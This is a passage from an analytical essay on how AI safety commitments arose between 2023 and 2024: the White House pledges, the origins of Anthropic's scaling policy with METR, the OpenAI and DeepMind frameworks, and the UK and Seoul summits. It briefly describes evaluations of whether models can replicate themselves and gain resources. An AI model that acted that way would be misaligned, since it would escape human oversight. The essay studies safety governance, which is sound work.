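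Government contracts might have mattered to some of the seven. In the fact sheet, the White House promised draft guidance on how federal agencies should buy and use AI. In September 2023, Smith told senators that procurement rules have a "proven track record" of changing industry practice (*Developing and Deploying AI Responsibly*, 2023). Microsoft, Amazon and Google sold cloud services to the government. But Anthropic and Inflection AI also signed, and as young start-ups they had far less federal business to lose.

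The Federal Trade Commission (FTC), which protects consumers, had enforcement powers. News of its investigation into OpenAI came out on 13 July, eight days before the signing, and critics in Tech Brew's *The problem with Big Tech's voluntary AI safety commitments* (2023) pointed to the investigation as the real regulatory pressure. But the drafting had begun in May, so the news cannot have started the process, and the FTC acts independently of the White House. Its powers may have affected the wording. WilmerHale's view was that nobody could enforce the commitments, but Davis Wright Tremaine warned that a company that broke a public promise could face an FTC case for deceiving consumers. Companies with good lawyers would therefore have wanted vague wording, and the text contains a lot of it. For example, the companies promised to "work toward" sharing information and committed "generally"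 to empowering their safety teams.

Officials could also offer things the companies wanted. After the May meeting, the companies asked for a session on cybersecurity threats, and the White House arranged one. Ee and O'Brien suggested that official support for sharing safety information might ease fears that cooperation among competitors would break antitrust law. A joint promise is also easier to keep than one made alone, because it binds competitors as well. Prabhakar made a related point in Fortune's *White House science adviser says new safeguards against A.I. risks will be coming* (2023). Asked which commitments had been hardest to get, she did not name one, but said the market limits how far a single company can go.

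This amounts to moderate pressure and a useful service, which were probably enough because the White House asked for little that was burdensome.

### What would the companies have done anyway?

OpenAI would almost certainly have continued to test its models and publish reports on them, since it did both for GPT-4 before the May meeting. It is less clear what Microsoft would have done. Technology Record's *Microsoft to support the White House on the future of AI* noted that the company had its own AI commitments before the agreement, and on 25 May it published a detailed plan for regulating AI. But Microsoft was then doing the work the White House had asked of it, so the plan is poor evidence of what it would have written unprompted. The Washington Times (2023) reported that Microsoft and Google embraced government rules more openly after meeting Biden's officials. In February, Smith had still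 expected the industry's own efforts to lead the way.

The Frontier Model Forum is better evidence. Anthropic, Google, Microsoft and OpenAI announced this industry body on 26 July, five days after the signing, to develop safety tests and share good practice. Four competitors can hardly agree on a joint organisation in five days, so they must have been planning it while they negotiated with the White House. In the second commitment, the companies promise to "establish or join" a forum for this purpose, which the four were about to do when they signed. The dates don't show whether they built the forum because officials asked for one, or were already building it and were happy to promise it.

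Those four are also the companies whose chief executives attended the May meeting. Amazon, Meta and Inflection AI signed the White House text but did not help found the forum, and Amazon and Meta joined it only in May 2024. Seven companies took part when the White House asked, compared with four at the founding of the industry-run forum. This suggests that without the government, the four might have issued a joint safety statement, while Amazon and Meta would probably have issued nothing that summer. This is about the closest comparison the episode allows, but it is imperfect because the founders set the conditions for membership and may not have wanted the others at first.

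Eight more companies signed on 12 September 2023: Adobe, Cohere, IBM, Nvidia, Palantir, Salesforce, Scale AI and Stability AI. Few of them were trying to build a model more powerful than GPT-4, so the scope clause left them with light duties. Signing gave them a place at a White House event and good relations with an administration that was writing AI rules. Those relations were valuable to Palantir, which earns much of its revenue from the US government. The signatures show that the White House could recruit companies well beyond the original group. They are also consistent with imitation and concern for reputation as motives, since by September a company that sold AI and had not signed was starting to stand out.

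Apple's decision is harder to attribute to the threat of an executive order, because it signed in July 2024, when the order had been in force for almost nine months. Apple had announced its first large set of generative AI features the month before. As a late entrant to the market, it had an obvious reason to accept the terms its competitors had accepted a year earlier, and by then refusing would have been harder to explain than signing.

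## Who was behind the first scaling policy?

In the White House commitments, companies promised to check whether a model could copy itself, but not to do anything in particular if it could. Researchers at METR and executives at Anthropic were already working on what a company should do in that case. Anthropic published the result, the first scaling policy, on 19 September 2023. It is hard to say whether outsiders caused it, because the METR researchers and Anthropic's founders had known each other for years.

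### From a test to a rule

METR began as ARC Evals, a project inside the Alignment Research Center (ARC), a non-profit founded by Paul Christiano. Christiano and Beth Barnes, who led the project, had both worked at OpenAI. The idea of testing models for dangerous capabilities seems to date from 2022. In the comments under *Anthropic leadership conversation*, an online post about Anthropic's founders, a former colleague of Barnes recalled her discussing it that spring with Jade Leung, another member of their team. The commenter didn't think the idea had come from Anthropic, but said it might have.

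By early 2023 METR had tested versions of GPT-4 and Claude. It published an account of the work on 17 March, three days after OpenAI released GPT-4. The researchers wanted to know whether a model, given suitable tools, could gain resources, copy itself and adapt to obstacles in the outside world. Kinniment, Sato and colleagues (2023) called this set of abilities "autonomous replication and adaptation" in *Evaluating Language-Model Agents on Realistic Autonomous Tasks*.

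Neither model came close to the danger point. In its August 2023 report, ARC Evals judged it highly unlikely that casual users could get these versions near it unless they could train the models further. But better prompts and tools greatly changed the results, and further training by the labs could strengthen the relevant abilities even when it was meant for other purposes. A reassuring result therefore didn't stay reliable for long. Somebody had to decide how often to repeat the tests and what a company should do when the results weren't reassuring.

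### Three accounts of where the idea came from

At the time, Anthropic gave METR most of the credit. In the policy, Anthropic described its commitments as in the spirit of a framework that Christiano and METR were developing, and of government proposals in the UK, the EU and the US. In the announcement, it credited METR with "originating and spearheading" the framework. Amodei repeated this at the UK's AI summit in November, saying that ARC had "initially suggested" such policies (*Dario Amodei's prepared remarks from the UK AI Safety Summit*, 2023). These statements deserve some weight because companies don't often give away credit for work they are proud of.

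In Amodei's later account, he played a larger part. In *Building Anthropic*, a filmed conversation among the founders that Anthropic released more than a year after the policy, he said that he and Christiano first discussed the idea in late 2022. They started with a cap, which would stop scaling at some point until researchers had solved certain safety problems. A single cap seemed strange because the company would have to lift it all at once, so they moved to a series of thresholds, each with its own tests and stronger safeguards. They also thought a third party should propose the idea, since other companies would be less likely to adopt a rule that came from a competitor. Christiano then designed the scheme while Anthropic worked on its own version.

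Amodei then said that Anthropic announced its policy within a month or two of Christiano announcing the concept. The published dates are in the opposite order, with METR's post coming a week after the policy. He may have misremembered or had a private presentation in mind.

Holden Karnofsky, who co-founded the grant-making organisation Open Philanthropy, gave a third account in February 2026. He wrote that in 2023 he had worked with METR to "develop and pitch" the basic idea. The acknowledgements in the 2023 post support this, but suggest that he contributed more to the pitching than to the developing. METR credited Christiano with much of the intellectual content and design, and thanked Karnofsky and a colleague, Chris Painter, for help with framing and language.

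Karnofsky gave three goals:

- The policies should force companies to work urgently on safeguards. A company that has publicly said a model needs certain protections will be embarrassed if it falls short, even if nobody can hold it to the promise.
- Companies would try out practices that governments could later require. Lawmakers find it easier to demand something that several developers already do.
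- Developers and outsiders would come closer to agreement about which dangers to look for and what evidence would reveal them.

He denied that a substantial voluntary pause was ever a core goal. He thought a few developers far ahead of everyone else might conceivably slow down somewhat because of such policies, but none of his three goals depended on that.

Karnofsky wrote this on the day Anthropic dropped its promise to pause, a change he had led, so he had an obvious reason to say that pausing had never been the goal. Amodei's account also seems to conflict with this denial, since it starts with a cap on scaling. The two are compatible if Karnofsky was describing only his own aims, as he said he was.

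The three accounts mostly fit together. Amodei, Anthropic's chief executive, talked with Christiano in late 2022, Christiano and METR worked out a framework, and Karnofsky helped present it to companies. But if Amodei is right about the 2022 conversation, nobody had to persuade him in 2023, and the pitch would have mattered more for his colleagues and for other labs.

### What the two documents share

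METR's post listed five things a good policy should cover. Anthropic's policy covers all five in more detail, and differs most on what to do about reckless competitors.

| Subject | METR's post, 26 September 2023 | Anthropic's policy, 19 September 2023 |
|---|---|---|
| Limits | Name the capabilities that would make further scaling unsafe; the examples are bioweapons and autonomous replication | The same two dangers, sorted into numbered safety levels |
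| Protections | Security against theft of the weights, and controls on use | The same division, with separate rules for storing a model and for using it |
| Evaluation | Catch early warning signs promptly | Fixed test intervals and a safety margin |
| Response | Be prepared to pause | A promise to pause, with steps for each kind of test result |
| Accountability | Let outsiders criticise the policy and key parties verify compliance | Board approval of changes, a responsible officer, and published results where possible |
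| If competitors race ahead | The developer may continue in some cases, if it openly admits that its scaling is no longer safe | Looser rules only in an extreme emergency |

METR's influence is clearest in the test for autonomy, which Anthropic developed in consultation with Christiano and METR. A model would reach level 3 if it passed at least half of a list of tasks, and it passed a task by succeeding once in ten tries. Anthropic set the bar this low because it expected that a model with a 10% success rate could easily be improved.

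Amodei told the UK summit that the safety levels came from Anthropic and that he had devised and proposed the system himself. METR's post has no such levels. It also lacks Anthropic's promise to write the rules for level 4 before training a level 3 model, which was the company's way of handling dangers that nobody could yet define. Amodei also described how Anthropic had turned the policy into requirements for its research and product teams, so that missing a safety deadline could delay training or a launch.

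Anthropic was stricter than its advisers about competitors. METR suggested that a developer might keep scaling if others were creating unacceptable risks and it had tried everything else, including intensive lobbying for regulation, as long as it told its staff, its board and the government. Anthropic's emergency clause set a much higher bar. In a footnote, Anthropic added that the existence of dangerous models elsewhere would not make it acceptable for its own model to be dangerous. In 2026 Karnofsky wrote that Anthropic had always reserved the right to revise key commitments if other developers didn't adhere to similar ones. The closest provision in the first version is the emergency clause, which is much narrower.

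Comparing the finished texts cannot show who borrowed from whom. METR published second and linked to Anthropic's announcement, so it could have taken some of the shared material from Anthropic. But Anthropic's acknowledgement shows that METR was already working on a framework before 19 September. Dated drafts might settle which clauses came from METR.

### Would Anthropic have written one anyway?

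The rival explanation is that Anthropic's founders left OpenAI because they cared about safety and would have written such a policy whoever advised them. The best evidence for this is a sentence in Anthropic's *Core views on AI safety* (2023), published on 8 March, six months before the policy. In it, the company said it planned to make "externally legible commitments" to develop models beyond a certain capability threshold only if it could meet safety standards, which is a scaling policy in outline. It also planned to let an independent organisation evaluate its models.

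But it came after the late-2022 conversation with Christiano, so we can't use it to separate his influence from the founders' own intentions. An earlier Anthropic document that included thresholds would be much better evidence. The second half of the sentence also developed more slowly. A year later, readers in the online discussion *Has Anthropic already made the externally legible* were still asking whether METR was supposed to be the independent evaluator.

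The founders' reasons for leaving OpenAI are less clear than the usual story suggests. Matuschak's *Anthropic AI* transcribes part of an early interview, the Future of Life Institute's *Daniela and Dario Amodei on Anthropic* (2022). In it Daniela Amodei, Anthropic's president and Dario's sister, said the group wanted to work together on a "focused research bet" on steerable and reliable AI. Dario described the bet as scaling plus safety. In the later filmed conversation, the founders spoke of duty and said none of them had wanted to start a company. One recalled being reluctant to leave, doubting that the world needed another AI lab, and favouring a non-profit that would do only safety research. Both accounts come from people with a company to promote, and the later one is more flattering to them.

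Their actions are better evidence. Anthropic trained the first version of Claude in the spring of 2022, months before OpenAI released ChatGPT, and used it for safety research instead of selling it. It began deploying Claude once the gap between the model and publicly available ones had narrowed. If that account is right, Anthropic gave up a chance to be first in what became an enormous market, though no official or competitor had asked it to. The policy also took effort. Amodei said he spent 10–20% of his time on it for three months and wrote several drafts from scratch, and that another founder spent half their time on it.

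Sceptics see the same people as having started the race. Several of Anthropic's founders built GPT-2 and GPT-3 at OpenAI, and in January 2020 they published research on scaling laws, which showed that models improve predictably with more data, computing power and size. The journalist Karen Hao reported in her book on OpenAI that Amodei wanted to train GPT-3 on all 10,000 chips of a new supercomputer, at a time when a few dozen counted as large-scale. Some colleagues wanted to scale up more gradually, but according to Hao, Amodei argued that scaling as fast as possible, without releasing the model immediately, would give OpenAI time to make it safe. Sceptics think the founders have always worked this way, speeding up the technology and giving safety as the reason.

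The founders said that safety and scaling work belonged together. In the filmed conversation, they explained that OpenAI's safety team did the scaling work partly because forecasts of AI progress would make people take safety seriously, and partly because the team needed larger models to train with human feedback, a method of steering a model by having people rate its answers. In March 2023, Anthropic similarly argued that serious safety research required access to the most capable models.

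Someone who sincerely held that view would write a policy that allowed scaling under conditions, but so would someone who wanted to keep scaling and look responsible. The policy's text is therefore weak evidence of whether Anthropic was sincere. The decision to hold Claude back is better evidence, though it depended on competitors from the start. Anthropic kept the model off the market while it was ahead of what the public had, and sold it once others had caught up.

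ARC Evals had public partnerships with both Anthropic and OpenAI in the summer of 2023, and METR wrote in September that it was consulting several parties about scaling policies. Only Anthropic had published one by then. If both labs had access to the same researchers, something inside Anthropic probably led it to act first, and its leaders' convictions are the most obvious candidate. This comparison between the labs would be stronger if METR had named the parties. Anthropic's lead of a few months could also just reflect its smaller size.

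### How far outside were the outsiders?

Christiano was an old colleague of Dario Amodei and Tom Brown, two of Anthropic's founders. In 2017 the three had published the main early paper on training with human feedback. On the day Anthropic announced its policy, it also named Christiano as one of the first five members of its Long-Term Benefit Trust. The trust had no financial stake in the company and would in time elect most of its board. The policy required the board to consult the trust before changing the rules, so Christiano, who had designed the framework and advised on Anthropic's version, was now also in a position to comment on revisions.

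Another of the five was Jason Matheny, the former White House adviser, who by then ran the research organisation RAND. Anthropic had consulted the team behind a forthcoming RAND report on protecting model weights when developing its security commitments.

Karnofsky is married to Daniela Amodei, as a commenter pointed out under an online copy of the announcement, *Anthropic's Responsible Scaling Policy and Long-Term Benefit*. The same thread contains a complaint that "the Open Philanthropy network" had taken all the powerful roles. The complaint exaggerates, but Open Philanthropy had made grants to ARC, and its main funder was an early investor in Anthropic. About a year after the policy appeared, Karnofsky began spending much of his time advising the company on it. He joined the staff in January 2025 and led the 2026 rewrite.

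These ties are not evidence of bad faith. METR also worked with OpenAI, and it wrote in its post that it expected voluntary commitments to be insufficient. But the ties weaken the claim that outside researchers persuaded Anthropic to adopt the policy, since there is no sign that it needed persuading. By his own account, Amodei, Anthropic's chief executive, wanted a third party to present the idea so that competitors would accept it. METR's position outside the company was therefore useful to Anthropic, and was partly something Amodei had asked for.

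METR and the founders came out of the same small circle, so their enthusiasm should not count as two independent signs that the idea was good. DiMaggio and Powell's normative mechanism, in which people carry shared standards from one organisation to another, describes this better than outside pressure does.

### Existence, date and design

Anthropic would probably have made some public promise about dangerous capabilities without METR as an organisation, because it had announced the plan by March 2023 and its leaders put a lot of their own time into it. It is less certain that Anthropic would have done so without both METR and Christiano. He was in the earliest conversation anyone has described, and nobody has said publicly which of the two men first suggested a cap.

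METR's role does little to explain when the policy was published. If the three months Amodei mentioned were the last three before publication, drafting began around mid-June, while the White House was still negotiating with the companies. Anthropic noted that its measures for current models overlapped substantially with what it had promised the White House in July. The policy came out six weeks before the UK summit, and officials were already talking about responsible scaling. METR's post linked to remarks on it by Michelle Donelan, the British technology secretary, and by a California state senator. A company that wanted governments to adopt its approach had good reason to publish before the summit, but this explanation is inferred from the dates, and no participant has confirmed it.

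METR had the most influence on the design. The autonomy test came from its work, and Anthropic says METR's framework inspired the basic rule, which ties each dangerous capability to protections and a pause. Without METR, Anthropic might have published something closer to its March sentence, with one threshold and a general reference to safety standards. The levels and the way the policy fits into the company's planning seem to be Anthropic's own.

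### Was it meant to replace a pause?

Anthropic offered to stop only if its tests found danger, whereas the open letter of March 2023 had called for an immediate pause. Some people who wanted an immediate pause saw the offer as a threat. One reader of the announcement wished the document didn't exist, arguing that self-regulation tends either to prevent laws or to give the state a template for them, and that a weak template would "actively harm" the campaign for a serious slowdown.

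Others objected to the name. Oliver Habryka, who runs the online forum LessWrong, complained that "responsible scaling policy" assumed that a company could scale responsibly and that scaling was the default. Nate Soares, who leads a research institute that has long warned of extinction from AI, wanted the default reversed, so that developers would scale further only if they had a specific need to. Both complaints were about the burden of proof. Anthropic's policy let the company continue until a test found warning signs, whereas the critics wanted it to show that the next model was safe before building it.

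METR responded on 26 October by editing its post to say that such policies are not a substitute for regulation "now or in the future". METR explained in a footnote that readers had worried it seemed to regard these policies as a good replacement for regulation, and to prefer conditional pauses to an immediate one, even if the immediate pause could be global and reliable. It added that its staff disagreed about pausing.

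Christiano wrote that autumn that a lasting, global and properly enforced pause would reduce the risk further than scaling policies could, but would be politically difficult and costly. He added that he would have serious reservations about the policies if he thought they made regulation harder. Karnofsky similarly argued that a worldwide pause would be best but was not achievable, and that a partial one could backfire. Karnofsky's statements support his later denial and are stronger evidence than the denial itself, because he made them more than two years before he had a broken promise to defend. Amodei told the UK summit that the policies were a prototype for regulation. A commenter replied that the speech still left companies free to race.

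The policy's designers set out to win over some of the people who wanted a pause by promising to stop if tests found danger, but there is little evidence that they set out to block a pause. Some readers took the promise to be firmer than it was. In a later comment on the announcement, one critic wrote that the policy did not strictly require a pause and that Anthropic was unlikely to pause before it had adequate safeguards.

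It is harder to judge whether the policies reduced support for a moratorium. No lab had paused in the six months after the open letter, so the policies did not displace a pause at any company. The critics were more worried about lawmakers, who might have asked for something stricter if the industry had not already offered them a model to copy.

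## Did OpenAI and Google DeepMind copy Anthropic?

OpenAI and Google DeepMind probably borrowed from Anthropic's policy, but they also had other reasons to write one. OpenAI published its Preparedness Framework on 18 December 2023, and Google DeepMind its Frontier Safety Framework on 17 May 2024. Before either appeared, the British government had asked these two companies and five others how they planned to scale up their models responsibly. So the policies may be alike because the companies copied one another, or because they were answering the same question.

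### The race to the top

Amodei has made the strongest version of the imitation claim. He told the Council on Foreign Relations in March 2025 that Anthropic had set an example for the industry and that its actions "often cause the other companies to follow us". He added "Not always", since Anthropic sometimes follows them. The dates rule out a quick response by most of the industry, so the claim is most plausible for OpenAI and Google DeepMind. Both could read Anthropic's policy before they finished their own, and both adopted its central idea of tying safeguards to dangerous capabilities. OpenAI's framework credited organisations that had published "Responsible Scaling Policies" and encouraged others to do something similar, and Anthropic was then the only major lab with such a policy.

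Anthropic calls the theory behind this a "race to the top". Competition normally pushes a lab to rush its safety work, because the lab that takes longest releases last. Under a scaling policy, a lab can build a more capable model only once it has the right safeguards, so wanting to keep up gives it a reason to finish them. Anthropic wrote in *Responsible Capability Scaling*, part of its reply to the British government, that it hoped competition would have this effect across the industry if every frontier lab adopted the standard. Jared Kaplan, one of its founders, told City AM the same month that he hoped competitors would embrace similar policies. Amodei extended the idea to governments in his prepared remarks at the UK summit, imagining companies and countries building on each other's ideas.

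The race-to-the-top theory predicts that labs will copy earlier safety policies and make their own at least as strict. A lab that only wants to avoid looking careless could publish a weaker one. Amodei later described other companies' response less favorably, writing in June 2026 that it had been hard to convince most policymakers and companies that anything but a laissez-faire attitude made sense.

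### What did the British government ask for?

In early September 2023, Michelle Donelan, the technology secretary, opened formal talks ahead of the summit, according to the UK Government's *Introduction to the AI Safety Summit* (2023). Two representatives of the prime minister began discussions with leading labs. Anthropic published its policy on 19 September, after these talks had started.

Donelan asked the companies that month to set out their safety policies. Officials wanted the answers published before the summit opened at Bletchley Park on 1 November. Anthropic first answered in a letter dated 5 October, as it noted in *Our response to the UK Government's internal AI safety policy enquiries*. Six companies published their replies on 27 October, according to the UK Government's *Leading frontier AI companies publish safety policies*, and Inflection AI published its reply later.

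The request covered nine areas of safety. Six of them matched promises that many of the companies had made to the White House in July. "Responsible capability scaling", the first item on the list, went further. Officials explained it in a guide, the UK Government's *Emerging processes for frontier AI safety* (2023), which came out on the same day as the replies. They suggested that companies should:

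- assess a model's risks before developing it, and keep monitoring them
- set risk thresholds in advance, with observable tests where possible
- commit to particular safeguards at each threshold, then check how much risk remains
- adapt the safeguards to each stage, from training to public release
- prepare to pause if a model reaches a threshold before the safeguards are ready
- share their risk assessments with governments and other AI companies
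- make people inside the company accountable, and let outsiders verify compliance

Officials described all this as a menu of ideas and did not require any of it.

A company that had never read Anthropic's policy could have produced something similar by following this guide. Under this common-cause explanation, one pressure acts on several companies at once, and the result can look like imitation. The explanation may also apply to Anthropic. In its reply, the company welcomed the British government's support for responsible capability scaling and said it wanted all frontier developers to adopt such policies. It added that "This motivated the publication" of its own policy. "This" could mean the government's support or Anthropic's wish to influence others. If it means the government's support, Britain influenced at least the timing of Anthropic's policy, as well as the companies that followed.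 Amodei said he had already been working on the policy for months.

However, the guide was not independent of Anthropic. It appeared 38 days after Anthropic's policy, and officials wrote that several companies were already putting responsible capability scaling into action. They also consulted companies, academics and campaigners while writing it. Google DeepMind could have picked up some of Anthropic's ideas from the guide without copying Anthropic directly.

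But the guide also went beyond Anthropic's policy. *Responsible Scaling*, by the think tank Institute for AI Policy and Strategy, compared the two and recommended that Anthropic define risk thresholds that others could verify.

### How did the seven companies reply?

The replies differed greatly. Nate Soares and Matthew Gray reviewed six of them in *Thoughts on the AI Safety Summit company policies* (2023), and Gray commented on Inflection's separately. The descriptions of Microsoft, Amazon, Meta and Inflection below rely on their reading. Soares wanted an indefinite halt to progress towards AI smarter than people, so he graded harshly, giving every company he reviewed an F.

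| Company | Reply |
|---|---|
| Anthropic | Pointed to its published policy and its promise to pause |
| OpenAI | Promised a policy and described an existing board that approved releases |
| Google DeepMind | Described its existing reviews and sketched a possible framework |
| Microsoft | Concentrated on security; did not mention biological or nuclear risks |
| Amazon | Gave detailed answers on security, with examples of past work |
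| Meta | Defended open release of models and disputed parts of the request |
| Inflection AI | Covered testing and security, but said little about the particular risks of its AI companion |

All seven companies received the request and could read Anthropic's policy. Only OpenAI and Google DeepMind went on to publish a scaling policy before the Seoul summit, so something inside these two companies must have mattered besides the request and Anthropic's example. Both already had researchers working on tests for dangerous capabilities, and Altman and Hassabis had signed the statement on extinction that May.

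### How OpenAI got to its framework

OpenAI announced its Preparedness team on 26 October, 37 days after Anthropic published its policy. OpenAI's *Frontier risk and preparedness* presents the announcement as one of the company's contributions to the summit. The team, led by Aleksander Madry, would write a "Risk-Informed Development Policy", which became the Preparedness Framework.

OpenAI already had something like a capability threshold. In its reply to the British government, the company described a Deployment Safety Board that it ran jointly with Microsoft (OpenAI, 2023). Neither company could release a model above a certain level of capability without the board's approval. The board first reviewed GPT-4, which came out six months before Anthropic's policy. OpenAI noted that the arrangement had some features of responsible scaling policies but covered only decisions to release a model,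 not decisions to train one.

OpenAI also explained that it would not call its policy a "responsible scaling policy," as Anthropic did, because better algorithms can make a model much more capable without any increase in scale. This reason is weak because Anthropic said in its own reply that "scaling" included better algorithms. OpenAI may simply have wanted to avoid a competitor's label. Either way, its staff clearly had responsible scaling policies in mind when they planned their own policy.

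OpenAI published the full framework almost seven weeks after the summit and about a month after Altman's brief removal as chief executive. Madry explained it to Axios by saying "We really need to have science" (*OpenAI touts ‘scientific approach’ to measure catastrophic risk*, 2023). OpenAI also called the framework one more way of meeting its July commitments, and *Aleksander Madry statement*, which Madry submitted to a Senate forum, repeats this. A company has little to lose by linking a new policy to an old promise, so the link is only slight evidence that the White House caused the framework.

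### How Google DeepMind got to its framework

Google DeepMind was working on a framework more than six months before it published one. Its *2023 UK AI Safety Summit Response* (2023) described a team from several departments that was exploring how to manage the risks of future models. One idea was to sort models into risk categories, with recommended safeguards for each. Before training, staff would put a model in a category by predicting its performance from that of similar models. During training, they would check that it wasn't far exceeding the prediction. After training, they would apply the category's safeguards, and an expert committee could relax them if tests showed less danger than expected.

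Google DeepMind's earlier design resembles Anthropic's safety levels in that both put a whole model in a category. Google DeepMind wrote it more than a month after Anthropic published its levels, so the company could have borrowed the idea. By May 2024, Google DeepMind had switched to separate thresholds for individual capabilities.

Semafor's *Google DeepMind launches new framework to assess the dangers of AI models* reported that the company was due to discuss the framework at the Seoul summit the following week. *DeepMind Frontier Safety Framework*, an online post sharing the announcement, hoped that the company had rushed out the six-page document before Seoul and would soon share something stronger. That was an outsider's guess, but the next version also came out about a week before a summit, in Paris, according to Semafor's *Google releases new AI safety framework* (2025). One release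 timed this way could easily be a coincidence, and a second makes that less likely, although by then the company had also promised to publish a framework before Paris.

### Comparing the three documents

| | Anthropic, September 2023 | OpenAI, December 2023 | Google DeepMind, May 2024 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Risk domains | Catastrophic misuse, especially biological weapons; autonomy | Cybersecurity; chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear threats; persuasion; autonomy | Autonomy; biosecurity; cybersecurity; machine-learning research |
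| Thresholds | Safety levels for the model as a whole | Low, medium, high or critical in each domain | Seven "critical capability levels" across the domains |
| When to test | Every fourfold rise in effective compute, and every three months | As often as needed, including after effective compute more than doubles | Every sixfold rise in effective compute, and every three months of further training |
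| If a model crosses a threshold | Pause until the next level's safeguards are ready | No release above "medium"; no further development above "high" | A plan for safeguards that weighs benefits and risks |
| Who decides | The board approves the policy and changes to it; an officer oversees compliance | The chief executive or a delegate; the board can overrule | A council of senior leaders already made recommendations about models in 2023 |

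OpenAI scored each model twice, before and after adding safeguards, and its limits on release and development depended on the second score. If a model could help someone with only basic biology training make a known biological weapon, OpenAI would score it "high" before safeguards and would have to tighten security against theft. It could keep developing the model, but could release it only if the safeguards brought the score down to "medium". Limiting access to trusted users might be enough. Under Anthropic's policy, the same model would probably be at level 3, and Anthropic would have to stop training it until the required security was in place.

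The rules on who decides also differed. OpenAI's Safety Advisory Group could make recommendations but not block decisions, and the company's leaders could act without it. Anthropic had made its policy a formal directive of the board, and its compliance officer reported to the Long-Term Benefit Trust.

Google DeepMind's *Frontier Safety Framework* left more to judgement, giving a range of possible safeguards for dangerous models. Google intended it to complement existing practices. One critic titled an online post *DeepMind's Frontier Safety Framework is weak and unambitious*.

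The evidence for a race to the top is therefore mixed. OpenAI covered more dangers than Anthropic and planned to test after smaller increases in computing power, but it let the chief executive make the decisions by default. Google DeepMind also covered more dangers than Anthropic, but it tested after larger increases and promised less about what it would do afterward.

### Which similarities point to copying?

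All three companies linked capabilities to safeguards, but this is weak evidence that one copied another, because they could have taken the idea from elsewhere. METR had recommended it to several companies and published it in September 2023, and British officials recommended it a month later.

The labs' lists of dangers suggest that they relied on shared advisers. In October 2023, OpenAI and Google DeepMind both planned to test for "autonomous replication and adaptation", a term from METR's tests, and for help with biological weapons, cyberattacks and persuasion. Anthropic had concentrated on weapons and autonomy, so the other two lists were closer to each other than to Anthropic's. METR had tested GPT-4 for OpenAI. Paul Christiano, who designed METR's framework and advised Anthropic, also reviewed a paper for the summit, the UK Government's *Capabilities and risks from frontier AI* (2023),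 which thanks him alongside William Isaac, a Google DeepMind researcher. Because so few specialists advised the labs, their lists would probably have been similar even without copying.

The best evidence of copying is in the testing schedule. Google DeepMind wanted a safety margin of at least six times effective compute, the same margin Anthropic had chosen, and both companies used a three-month interval. British officials had recommended a safety margin without giving a number. Six is not an obvious choice, so Google DeepMind probably took it from Anthropic or from someone who had advised both companies.

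The similarity between OpenAI's and Anthropic's wording is weaker evidence of copying. Both companies measured a model's help with weapons against what someone could find in textbooks and search engines. But OpenAI's testers had already compared GPT-4 with ordinary search tools before its release, so the company had no need to borrow the comparison. OpenAI didn't borrow Anthropic's levels either. The online review *On DeepMind’s Frontier Safety Framework* pointed out that OpenAI and Google DeepMind both graded individual capabilities, whereas Anthropic's levels were broader. If Google DeepMind copied this approach from anyone, OpenAI is the more likely source.

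Google DeepMind credited the British approach when it announced its policy. *Introducing the Frontier Safety Framework* (Dragan, King and Dafoe, 2024) describes the policy as following "Responsible Capability Scaling" and links to the British guide. That is some evidence of the government's influence, though a company might also prefer to credit a government over a competitor. Version 3.0 of Google's *Frontier Safety Framework*, from September 2025, lists more influences, including the guide, METR, and Anthropic's and OpenAI's policies. By then the companies had been reading each other's work for two years, so we can't tell from the list which of these influenced the original policy in May 2024.

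### What if Anthropic had published nothing?

Without Anthropic's example, OpenAI would probably still have published something about catastrophic risks by early 2024. The British talks had begun before Anthropic's policy appeared, and OpenAI already had a board that reviewed powerful models before release. In July 2023, OpenAI had also promised to keep developing its governance practices and to invest in research on dangerous capabilities. The largest change in December was the limit on development, which the earlier board review did not include. Without Anthropic, OpenAI might have promised only to hold back the release of a dangerous model. But METR was also recommending limits on development, so although Anthropic probably influenced OpenAI's decision, its example was not essential.

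The answer for Google DeepMind is less certain. It had an unfinished framework in October 2023, and it wanted the industry to share a process for managing risk, which gave it a reason to move towards whatever its competitors adopted. If Anthropic had published nothing, Google DeepMind might have kept its categories of models for longer or waited to see what OpenAI did. It would probably have used different numbers in its testing schedule.

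The idea could also spread without a summit. METR's *Common elements* mentions a policy from Magic, an AI coding company, which promised not to release frontier coding models before testing them for dangerous capabilities. Magic was not among the seven companies that Britain had asked or the original 16 signatories in Seoul, so it must have had some other reason, such as persuasion by researchers or the example of larger labs.

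Without the Bletchley summit, OpenAI would have had no occasion for its October announcement, in which it publicly promised to write a policy. It might also have taken longer to finish the policy, although no summit deadline explains the December date. Google DeepMind's timing depended more on the summits. Without the Seoul summit as well, it would probably have published its policy later than May 2024, and perhaps at greater length.

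## What did the Seoul pledges add?

The Seoul pledges added a deadline. When the British government asked seven companies for their scaling policies in 2023, Microsoft, Amazon, Meta and Inflection AI replied without providing one. In May 2024 all four promised to publish a safety framework before the next summit, which opened in Paris on 10 February 2025. Three of them published one that month. The deadline almost certainly explains the timing, and it probably explains why several companies had a framework at all by then, but it had much less effect on the quality of the frameworks.

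### What the text required

The UK and Republic of Korea governments grouped eight numbered promises under three outcomes. The first five promises concern managing risk. A company would assess its models before releasing them, and "as appropriate" before and during training. It would set thresholds for intolerable risk, with specific examples, and describe its safeguards and what it would do if a model crossed a threshold. It would also keep investing in its ability to do these things. The second outcome, accountability, contains one promise, to assign people and resources to the work. Under the third, transparency, companies would publish how they were keeping the pledges, share more detail with governments, and explain what part outsiders played in checking them.

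The companies promised not to develop or deploy a dangerous model, but each sets its own thresholds and judges for itself whether its safeguards keep the risk below them. A company can define a threshold by what a model can do, by an estimate of risk, or by the setting in which people use the model. Two companies could therefore both keep the promise even if one stopped at a far lower level of danger than the other.

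The signatories also affirmed all eight White House commitments, in slightly different words, as "current best practices". Seven signatories, including xAI and Mistral AI, had not made those promises before. The Seoul text also covers models that "match or exceed" the most advanced ones, while the White House text covered only models more powerful than the frontier of the day. A lab could therefore no longer avoid the duties by only matching its best competitor, though a lab that lagged behind perhaps still could.

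*New voluntary commitments AI Seoul Summit*, an early online reaction, called the deal basically a promise to write responsible scaling policies, and almost the best commitment one could hope for. It also warned that people might not notice if a company wrote a meaningless policy.

### How the 16 companies came to sign

Little is public about how officials recruited the companies. The UK government's *Historic first as companies spanning North America, Asia, Europe and Middle East* (2024) announced that Britain and Korea had "secured" the commitments, but no one seems to have published an account as detailed as Brad Smith's of the White House talks.

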